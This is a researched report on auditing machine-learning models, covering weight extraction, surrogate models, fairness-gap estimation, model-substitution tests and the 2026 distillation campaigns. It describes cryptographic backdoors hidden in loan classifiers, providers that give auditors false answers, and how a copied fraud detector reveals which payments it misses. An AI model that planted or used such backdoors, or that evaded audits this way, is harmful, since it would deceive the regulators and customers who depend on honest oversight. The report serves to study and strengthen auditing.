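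Recovered weights could also help explain individual decisions. In some jurisdictions, including the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. Around any one applicant, a ReLU network is exactly linear. In the two-neuron example, an applicant with inputs between 0 and 1 has a score of 11x₁ + 2x₂ + 3, so the first input counts 5.5 times as much as the second. Queries alone can measure these slopes, but the weights also give the exact boundaries of the region where the explanation holds.

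It is uncertain how much having the weights adds in practice. When Liu and Yang gave a language model the weights of two clinical networks, its descriptions of the networks barely improved. A recovered network may also have different neurons from the original. For neurons that are almost always active, the method of Ito and colleagues recovers only mixtures. These mixtures produce the right outputs, but an auditor who interpreted one would be describing something the original network doesn't contain.

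### From the copy to the original

All these findings concern the copy. If its output differs from the original's by at most ε for every input in the range, they carry over with a small correction:

| Finding about the copy | Consequence for the original |
|---|---|
| The score never exceeds 0.70 | The score never exceeds 0.70 + ε |
| One applicant's score exceeds 0.70 by more than ε | The same applicant's score exceeds 0.70 |
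| Changing gender never changes the score by more than 0.01 | It never changes the score by more than 0.01 + 2ε |
| Two applicants get the same decision, and both scores are more than ε from the threshold | Both get that decision |

For the network with 128 hidden neurons, Carlini and colleagues report a maximum error of 2^−24.7, or about 4 in 100 million. If an auditor proved that the copy's score never exceeds 0.70, the original's score would never exceed 0.70000004. If the lender's threshold is exactly 0.70, the auditor can allow for the error by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.6999.

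The extraction error is very small compared with other sources of error in verification. Most tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks round. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore did not penalise a counterexample if the network's computed output missed the required value by up to 0.0001, which is more than 2,000 times the extraction error.

The auditor doesn't know ε, because the method Carlini and colleagues used to calculate it requires the true weights. Even with both sets of weights, finding the exact maximum difference between the two models' outputs is NP-hard, so they calculated an upper bound instead. An auditor can only compare the models' answers on sample inputs.

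Suppose the auditor does this for a million random inputs and the two outputs never differ by more than ε. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures, that the outputs differ by more than ε on at most about 3 inputs in a million. The comparison would take 28 hours at ten queries a second. Lowering the limit to 3 in a billion would take a thousand times as long.

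The limit on how often the copy is wrong applies only to the kind of inputs the auditor sampled. If the auditor sampled typical loan applications, the limit covers ordinary customers. If the auditor sampled random numbers, the limit provides little information about customers, because realistic applications may make up a tiny share of all possible combinations. In either case, the copy could be wrong about every input that contains a rare trigger.

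A proof about the copy is therefore weaker evidence about the original. The proof covers all inputs, but the evidence that the two models agree is statistical and allows exceptions. The auditor can conclude that the original's score rarely exceeds 0.70 on inputs like those sampled. To conclude that it never does, the auditor would have to assume that the extraction found every neuron that matters. That may be reasonable for a network with one hidden layer trained in the usual way. It was false for the eight-layer networks that Liu and colleagues extracted, where missing weights affected the output for about a quarter of inputs.

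Agreement on sampled inputs doesn't confirm the individual weights either. Biswas and colleagues produced copies that almost always gave the right labels despite having many wrong signs, and studying the neurons in such a copy would be pointless.

### Backdoors missing from the copy

Differences between the copy and the original matter most when someone has hidden something in the original. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a dishonest trainer who secretly controls a bank's loan classifier, and they base one of their backdoors on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message without the secret key.

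The doctored classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of several amounts, as a possible signature. It checks whether the signature is valid alongside its normal calculation. Ordinary applicants never have a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally for them. The trainer can use the secret key to calculate digits that form a valid signature for a paying customer, and the classifier then approves that customer's loan. A neural network can do all of this, and with certain signature schemes it needs no more layers than the original, or four if the original has fewer.

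An auditor who sends queries would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, so in any feasible number of queries the doctored classifier gives the same answers as one without a backdoor. An extraction method based on those answers will recover the same weights in both cases, and the copy will not contain the backdoor. The auditor might prove that the copy refuses everyone whose debts exceed a certain level, and find no disagreement with the original in a million comparisons, even though the trainer's customers could still use the backdoor in the original to get loans.

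Someone with the lender's own file of weights would have a better chance of finding the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from people who can read the weights. But even a reader who found the check could not trigger it without the secret key. Further training might not remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and standard training never changes its weights.

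Simpler triggers show the same difference between having the weights and extracting them. An auditor using only queries would almost certainly never find the trigger in the earlier 3-SAT network. In the 2026 competition, verification tools were given 100 networks, each containing a 3-SAT problem with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100, finding an assignment where one existed and proving there was none in the rest. Verification can thus expose some hidden triggers, but it would not help an auditor who had extracted only zeros, because that copy would no longer contain the trigger.

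The second kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe would survive an exact extraction. It affects certain networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to an input changes the network's decision. The auditor's copy would contain the backdoor, but if the cryptographic assumptions are correct, the auditor would have no feasible way to detect it.

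Verification tools can't avoid this problem. Suppose a tool could quickly prove that honestly trained networks of this kind have no such weakness. It could never prove this for a doctored network, because the claim would be false, so the tool would distinguish the two kinds. That contradicts the result that no efficient method can distinguish them. For large enough networks of this type, an efficient verification tool must therefore leave honest models undecided as well.

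Goldwasser and colleagues suggest one safeguard that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank can make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each, and average the classifier's answers. This takes only a few queries per decision and works if the noise is larger than the changes that activate the backdoor. But it makes the classifier somewhat less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it.

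### Training data, filters and use

An auditor with the lender's exact weights would still lack much of the information an audit needs. The auditor could see how strongly debt lowers a score, but not whether the lender trained the model on a million past loans or on the customers of a single branch. Casper and colleagues note that auditors need the training data to investigate privacy and copyright, and to find out whether the developer trained the model on the questions later used to test it. To measure the model's accuracy, an auditor also has to know which borrowers repaid.

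The model is usually only one part of a system. A lender may reject some applications before they reach the network, or send large ones to an employee. The auditor's queries pass through these stages too, so a rule that rejects everyone under 21 would look like a sudden jump in the model's output. The methods for recovering ReLU networks aren't designed for such jumps. If the auditor recovered the network anyway, the copy might approve applicants whom the lender always refuses.

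The consequences also depend on how people use the score. The lender chooses the threshold and can change it without altering any weights. Staff may always follow the score, or overrule it for customers they know. A fraud model that wrongly flags one payment in a thousand is a minor nuisance if the bank texts the customer to confirm the payment, but a serious problem if the bank freezes the account for a week. The lender may also retrain the model every month, and the auditor's proofs would then describe a version no longer in use.

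## Does an audit need the exact weights?

Many audits don't need the exact weights because their purpose is to answer a much narrower question. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a lender approves men more often than women needs only the difference between the two approval rates. Auditors have several ways to answer such questions with less effort than recovering the weights.

### Surrogates people can read

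One way to audit a model without its exact weights is to train a surrogate that people can read. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, used decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Despite the paper's title, their method is distillation and recovers no weights. Their program estimates from training data what typical inputs look like, generates many new ones, and queries the model with them. It then uses the answers to choose each question in the tree. They limited the trees to 31 nodes, so each tree sorts inputs into at most 16 groups. For three classifiers of tumours and wines, the trees still matched the model with scores between 0.91 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

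Trees like these can expose crude mistakes. Bastani and colleagues trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included a column with the time until it returned, which reveals the answer. Across ten random splits of the data, all ten trees contained the column, and six tested it first.

A subtler test used ten models that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, each approximated by a decision tree. Seven of the trees included a question about gender, and the corresponding models' predictions for male and female students differed by 0.49 points on average. For the other three models the average difference was 0.25 points, but an auditor who read only the trees would have missed it. More queries would not necessarily have helped. Bastani and colleagues proved that with enough queries their tree approaches the best one their step-by-step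 procedure can build, but that tree may still differ from the model.

### Four risk scores

Sometimes the auditor can't query the model and has only a file of past cases with their scores. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained two models on such files, one to imitate the score and the other to predict the actual outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Both models mainly add up a separate contribution from each input, so the researchers could plot the contributions and compare them. Where the plots differ, the score may depend on an input more or less than the outcomes justify.

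They applied this to four risk scores:

| Score | What it predicts | Typical error of the copy | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | Whether someone the New York police stop has a weapon | 0.00 on a scale of 0 to 5 | The copy reproduced the scoring rule exactly |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | 17.2 on a scale of 0 to 500 | The copy relied on the eight inputs the police said they used, and not on eight others, including race and sex |
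| Lending Club | Default on a loan | 2.6 on a scale of 2 to 36 | The score reacted less to the 2007–2008 housing crisis than defaults did |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 2.0 on a scale of 1 to 10 | The score rated African Americans and women as riskier than the outcomes suggested |

The Stop-and-Frisk score was one of two checks on the method. It is a published rule that gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers used it to score 126,457 records themselves, and the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with zero for every other input. For a model this simple, a good surrogate contains the exact weights.

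COMPAS is a proprietary score used in American criminal courts, and none of the copies imitated it well. A more flexible model did no better than the readable one. Cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised the typical error only from 2.0 to 2.1, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

Tan and colleagues suspected that their file lacked some of the inputs that COMPAS uses. If a missing input also helps to predict reoffending, their two models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

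Missing inputs can make a surrogate misleading. Suppose a score depends on employment history, which the auditor's file lacks, and employment differs between racial groups. The surrogate may then attribute the effect of employment to race. The COMPAS result therefore doesn't show that the score uses race as an input. Tan and colleagues list several possible explanations for such differences and say that choosing between them takes further tests. They also warn that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination. An auditor who could query COMPAS could determine whether it uses race by comparing its scores for pairs of defendants who differ only in race.

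### Estimating one number

An auditor who can query the model may not need a copy of any kind. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied how many queries it takes to estimate demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

gap = Pr(approved | woman) − Pr(approved | man).

The simplest method is to submit randomly chosen applications from each group and compare the model's approval rates. The table shows how many applications this takes for 95% confidence, using the standard formula for sampling error and assuming the worst case, in which both rates are near 50%.

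| Precision of the gap | Applications per group | Total queries | Time at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 770 | 1,540 | 3 minutes |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 9,600 | 16 minutes |
| 1 point | 19,200 | 38,400 | 64 minutes |
| 0.1 points | 1.92 million | 3.84 million | 4.4 days |

A network with a billion weights takes no more queries than one with a thousand, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. Many different models have the same gap, and the auditor doesn't have to find out which one the lender uses.

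But the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the precision, so ten times the precision takes 100 times the queries. Measuring the gap to within 0.1 points by sampling takes more queries than the 3 million that Carlini and colleagues used to extract a network with 100,480 weights. An auditor who had that network's weights could calculate the gap as precisely as the data on applicants allowed, and could then answer questions about age or disability without further queries. Extraction can therefore take fewer queries than sampling when an auditor has many precise questions about a small model that returns raw outputs.

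For very simple models, learning the model can take fewer queries even when the system returns only labels. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above some threshold between $0 and $100,000. An auditor can find the threshold to within a dollar in 17 queries by repeatedly halving the interval. If the auditor knows the incomes of male and female applicants, they can then calculate the gap in approval rates without further queries.

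Yan and Zhang extended this idea to linear classifiers with d inputs. For example, a model might approve an applicant when 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 > 0. The decision changes at x₁ = 2 when x₂ is zero, and at x₂ = 4 when x₁ is zero. These two points determine the weights up to a common factor, so this audit is a small case of parameter extraction. The auditor still doesn't need every weight, because the method skips any input whose weight is too small to noticeably affect the result.

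For linear classifiers and groups whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions, Yan and Zhang proved that the best method takes roughly d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of inputs and ε is the precision required. With 30 inputs and a precision of one percentage point, 1/ε² is 10,000, so learning the model takes far fewer queries than random sampling. But if a type of model is flexible enough to fit far more than 1/ε² arbitrary labels, then in some cases no method does much better than random sampling.

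### Bias probes

Each answer also gives the auditor information that could help copy the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, tried to reduce this leakage. In their scheme, the auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the provider returns only the differences between the decisions. With one woman and one man, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the woman, −1 if it approves only the man, and 0 if it approves or rejects both. If the model approves 60% of women and 50% of men, the answers average 0.1, however the auditor pairs the applicants.

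A bias probe is a function that predicts these differences from the applicants' data. The auditor's program starts with a large set of candidate probes, queries only pairs for which the remaining candidates' predictions differ, and discards the candidates whose predictions don't match the answer. The finished probe shows where the gap is widest. On the COMPAS data, for example, the gap was larger for non-Caucasian people with several earlier arrests.

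Ajarra and Basu compared this with three other auditors. One sampled decisions directly, one reconstructed the model from a list of candidates, and the third used Yan and Zhang's method. After 1,000 queries the probes generally gave the smallest error, although reconstruction had no error when it picked the right candidate. For a linear model trained on the COMPAS data, the estimated gap was off by 0.00002 with the probes and by 0.00005 with Yan and Zhang's method.

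The researchers measured leakage by counting how many candidate models still fit the answers to the auditor's queries. If an auditor starts with 1,000 candidates and 20 remain, the audit has leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. The probes leaked substantially less than reconstruction at every number of queries tested.

The protection is only partial, because any answer other than 0 reveals both decisions. With approval rates of 60% and 50% and randomly matched pairs, half of the answers would reveal both. The protection weakens with more groups. Four applicants can receive 16 combinations of decisions, and the answer identifies the combination unless the model approves all four or refuses all four. Ajarra and Basu also proved that it is NP-hard to choose a small set of these queries that would identify the model in every case. But this only makes it hard to plan an efficient extraction,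 which an auditor with a larger budget might not need.

The scheme also depends on the provider to calculate the differences, since an auditor who queries an ordinary service sees each decision separately.

### Checking which model is running

An audit is of little use if customers get a different model from the one the auditor examined. Output signatures can reveal a substitution when a service returns enough scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that needs only the model's text output.

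The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference model, collects several answers from each, and counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 20 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 20, and an answer from each match at only 17. The distance between the two sources is then

20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6.

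If both sources ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether the distance could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it after each shuffle. The auditor reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the original.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting compressed weights or a hidden watermark in the model's text. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when that training used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues substituted a different model, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs from the same family, where it succeeded about three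 times in four.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models. The test flagged eleven of them as different from the weights Meta had published, while chance alone would produce one or two false alarms. Some were further from the published model than a different model would have been. Each check cost less than a dollar.

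*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test distinguished one service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" from the official versions on two sets of exam questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

For an open model, the auditor can download the weights and run the model as a reference. For a closed one, the auditor can compare new answers with earlier ones from the same service. This comparison shows whether the model has changed, but not whether it was originally the promised model.

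### False answers to auditors

All these methods assume that the provider answers auditors as it answers everyone else. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues recount a case that Reuters reported in 2025 in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026). Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements it found. The library then looked clean to the regulators, and Meta avoided the expense of checking advertisers systematically.

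A provider can falsify a fairness audit by changing very few answers. To hide an amount g of the gap between two groups, it has to change at least g × n answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the audit. In an audit of 200 women and 200 men, hiding one percentage point takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers. The auditor could check for false answers by including applicants whose true decisions are already known, for example from the public version of the service. With five such applicants, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the provider, the auditor would detect the falsification only about 2% of the time.

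Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of applicants. The auditor and the provider agree on, say, 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The provider runs the model on all 2,000 and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, so the provider can't change them later. The auditor then looks up 400 of the answers through private information retrieval, a way to read database entries without the owner learning which ones. A lookup takes about a tenth of a second, even in a one-gigabyte database.

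The provider now has to prepare for any selection. By the paper's formula, 220 false answers are enough to hide one percentage point with a 95% chance of passing. Most of these are a margin against an unlucky draw, and a provider that calculated more carefully might need fewer. With 220, the five known applicants would expose the provider about 37% of the time. In experiments on real data, hiding the selection often doubled the chance of detection, but it helped little when one group was small. In a collection of social-media posts where the smaller group made up 8%, detection remained unlikely even with 50 known cases.

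Ajarra and Basu's bias probes use a different defence against false answers. For each query, the auditor also asks about many similar pairs and uses the most common answer. In a test on the COMPAS data, a simulated provider falsified answers with 40% probability. The probes' error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the provider never concealed the unfairness in five runs. For the auditor that reconstructed the model, the error rose from zero to 0.074, and the provider concealed the unfairness 20% of the time. That auditor discards every candidate that contradicts an answer, so one false answer can eliminate the true model. The probes' defence works only if most answers about similar pairs are honest, so a provider could defeat it by lying consistently about one kind of applicant.

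Recovering the weights would not protect against false answers if the provider recognises the auditor and answers every query from a second, fairer network. The auditor would then have the exact weights of a model that no customer encounters. Extraction also makes an auditor easier to recognise, since it can take millions of queries, many of them almost identical. The auditor could not hide these queries with private retrieval, because the two sides fix the list of applicants in advance, while extraction requires the auditor to choose queries in response to earlier answers.

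Exact weights would still make careless lying riskier. If a provider changes a few answers by hand, probably no network of the expected shape fits all the answers, and the extraction may fail or leave contradictions. The auditor can also compare an exact copy's outputs with the decisions that real customers received. If the copy approves someone the lender refused, the auditor has a reason to ask why, although a rule outside the network may be responsible.

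### Changes after the audit

A provider can also answer every query honestly and then replace the model. Yan and Zhang consider a provider that may switch to any model of the same type that gives the same answers to the auditor's old queries. If the answers differed, the auditor could expose the change by repeating those queries. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate after any such switch.

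This guarantee can require far more queries than the estimate. Suppose one group has 1,000 possible applicants, and the company's models are flexible enough to produce any combination of decisions about them. A few dozen random queries give a rough estimate of the group's approval rate. But after 400 queries, the company can still decide the other 600 cases however it likes, so it can move the rate anywhere within a range of 60 percentage points.

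Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that a cleverer choice of queries can't solve this problem for very flexible models. If the models can produce any combination of decisions, the range of gaps still open to the company after the audit is

2 − (share of women audited + share of men audited).

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the range of possible values is 2 wide before the audit. Auditing 10% of each group narrows it only to 1.8. The width doesn't depend on which women and men the auditor chooses, so a random selection does as well as any other.

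Godinot and colleagues also measured this range for linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (which combine many small trees) on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of the data. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate versions left the company little room to evade the audit. But a company can choose a more flexible version, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset. They conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access, or require certificates of fairness that they can check.

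Exact weights would help an auditor detect whether the company switched models after the audit. The company knows which queries the auditor sent and can keep those answers unchanged. With a copy of the old model, the auditor can compare its answers with the live service's on applications the company has never seen. If a change affects 1% of decisions, 300 random queries will very probably reveal it. Without a copy, the auditor could repeat the audit with new applicants. That takes more queries but measures the new gap directly, whereas a mismatch with the copy shows only that the model has changed, perhaps through routine retraining.

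A rule against all changes would therefore be too strict. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that audits can take several months, during which a company may have good reasons to update its model. They criticise Yan and Zhang's approach because it can take as many queries as reconstructing the model. A company that had to keep all those answers the same would have to keep essentially the same model.

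The auditor doesn't need the current model's weights if the company says what kind of model it plans to use next. The auditor works from a sample of the current model's decisions and doesn't need to know what kind of model produced them. In the weaker version of the audit, the auditor finds one new model with the same gap as the current one. In the stronger version, the auditor finds all such models, and the company may choose freely among them. Both versions are possible whenever the set of candidate models is finite, but the stronger one is impossible for types of model that can fit arbitrarily many labels.

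This arrangement works only for updates the company announces. If the company replaces the model in secret, the auditor has to query the service again to find out, with or without a copy of the old weights.

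## How does extraction by auditors fit with protecting models from theft?

An auditor who extracts a lender's network sends the same queries as a thief. Both submit pairs of almost identical loan applications and compare the scores. The lender can't tell from the applications who sent them, or whether the sender will test the model for discrimination or sell a copy to a rival. A lender that tries to stop thieves will therefore stop auditors too, unless it has agreed to give them access.

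### What providers want to protect

Most of the recent dispute about copying concerns distillation, not parameter extraction. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that many developers distil models with permission, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI objects to what it calls adversarial distillation, which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another.

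Security specialists and legislators often use the term "model extraction" both for calculating a model's weights from queries and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training a clone on them. RAND's *Model Extraction*, for instance, describes distillation. Rules aimed at distillers can therefore also apply to an auditor who calculates weights.

Providers want to protect their investment because imitating a model costs far less than developing it. Representative Pat Harrigan said in an interview for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) that foreign rivals could stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the spending.

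Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An exact copy of the weights would still refuse dangerous requests if the original had learned to do so in training. However, it would lack the filters and account checks that the provider runs around the model, and whoever held the copy could train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one open Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

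For a small model, the main danger of theft is that people will learn to get around it. A fraudster who had the weights of a bank's fraud detector could calculate which payments it would miss.

The most serious of these arguments don't apply to the models whose weights researchers can extract. A network that scores loan applications can't help anyone build a weapon. Some language models might, but researchers can't extract their parameters. A provider's objections to an auditor extracting a credit model are mainly about trade secrets and fraud. But the rules and defences that providers have introduced mostly don't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

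### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude, which it doesn't offer commercially in China:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers; it also collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
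| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

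Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model and called it intellectual property theft. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed researchers as well as companies.

On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record a model keeps while working through a task. The earliest activity it found dated from the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

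Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made wider accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

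None of these accounts describes anyone calculating a model's weights, which would take far more queries relative to the model's size. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than half the 370,000 queries that Carlini and colleagues used in 2020 to extract a network with 4,020 weights. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported total less than a fiftieth of the 930 million queries that Liu and colleagues used on a network with about 25,000 weights.

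### How a provider's defences affect an audit

#### Rate limits

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries a customer can send. Suppose a service allows 60 a minute, or 86,400 a day. A fairness audit that measures the gap between two groups' approval rates to within one percentage point would take 38,400 queries, or about 11 hours. A distiller could collect 150,000 answers in less than two days. Extracting the 2020 network with 128 hidden neurons would take five weeks, and the CIFAR-10 network with eight narrow layers 29 years. A limit that barely slows a distiller can therefore rule out parameter extraction.

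#### Monitoring

Providers can also look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a distillation campaign. Anthropic looks for very large volumes, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on abilities that are valuable for training. The three US agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price.

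An auditor extracting weights would show several of the same signs as a thief. The accounts in Anthropic's report sent about 700 queries each on average. Three million queries from one auditor's account would be more than 4,000 times that average, and many of them would be almost identical.

The auditor will probably lose access. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI closes thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and that it tries to remove whole networks at once. Closing accounts works only partly against determined distillers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described how, within hours, new accounts replaced those that Anthropic had banned. An auditor who works openly under a real name has no replacement accounts, so a ban is more effective against the auditor than against the distillers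 it was meant for.

#### Identity checks

Providers can't tell auditors from thieves by the content of their queries, so checking who customers are is more promising. But fraudsters pose as researchers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

Honest researchers now have to provide more evidence that they are honest, but once they have, a provider could in principle exempt them from limits and automatic bans. This makes the audit less reliable, because a provider that knows which account belongs to the auditor can give that account false answers.

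#### Less detailed answers

Besides withholding log-probabilities, some services hide the model's full reasoning. Xinzhiyuan describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained copies of the same base model on either complete reasoning records or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on complete records generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. This supports OpenAI's decision to show only summaries, but auditors lose information too. The full reasoning might show, for example, that the model had noticed it was being tested.

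#### Altered answers

The three agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Of their advice, this is the most troubling for auditors, because it would be very effective against parameter extraction. In the one-neuron network from earlier, the auditor had to measure a difference of 0.00006 between two answers. If the provider shifted one of them by 0.003, the error would be 50 times that difference. Rounding and protective training hinder extraction in a similar way, though researchers have defeated some versions of both on small networks.

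A fairness audit would still be valid if credit scores were off by 0.003, because an error that small would change the decision only for applicants very close to the threshold. But altering a language model's answers could change their content. If a provider mistook an auditor for a distiller and altered the answers, the auditor would be testing a model that ordinary customers never encounter, and might not notice.

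### The response in Washington

In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of running campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models.

That month, two Republican members of Congress introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require the government to identify foreign "model extraction attacks" on American models and publish a list of the people and companies responsible. The government could also freeze their assets and restrict exports to them. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office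 estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031 and affect very few people and companies. The full House had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to do so.

Whether the bill could apply to an auditor depends partly on how it defines a model extraction attack. The version introduced in April defines it as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid using the model for such purposes. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, their concentration on particular abilities and the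 use of several accounts. The bill's opening section includes weights and architectures among the capabilities at risk.

Suppose a European consumer group extracts the weights of an American company's credit model, even though the terms of use forbid copying it. The bill covers any American model with secret weights that customers reach through an interface controlled by its owner, so the model need not be powerful. The group is foreign, has made a replica and has broken the terms, so it appears to fit the definition. The definition exempts work that follows the terms or has the owner's permission, but not unauthorised research in the public interest. An American auditor who did the same thing would be outside the bill, which is aimed at foreigners. The government would be unlikely to sanction a consumer group, but the group's lawyers would have to consider the possibility.

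A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. Johnson reported in October that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. It covers attacks by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The institute would have to distinguish these attacks from ordinary sharing among developers, and could write the definition so that it also excludes audits. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction, by which it meant distillation.

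### Once the auditor holds a copy

If an auditor extracts a bank's fraud detector, the bank has to worry about a copy outside its control. RAND warns that thieves can use a copied model as a "training range", where they look for weaknesses before they attack the original. An exact copy is particularly useful for this because tricks that work on it will also work on the original, apart from cases within the tiny extraction error, whereas tricks that work on a distilled surrogate may fail.

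Suppose the detector blocks payments that score above 0.70, and one payment scores 0.74. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the smallest change to the payment's amount or timing that would lower its score to 0.69, which is useful for the audit. Anyone who stole the auditor's laptop could do the same for thousands of fraudulent payments, and the bank would not see them preparing because they could test on the copy without sending the bank any queries.

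A copy can cause harm in other ways. The auditor may also work for the bank's competitors. Having the weights may make it easier to find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. If the auditor published the weights, perhaps to let others check the findings, the bank could never make them secret again.

The less often a bank retrains its detector, the longer the risk lasts. If it retrains every month, an old copy soon becomes less useful to a thief (and to the auditor). Theft would do more harm to a bank that keeps the same detector for years.

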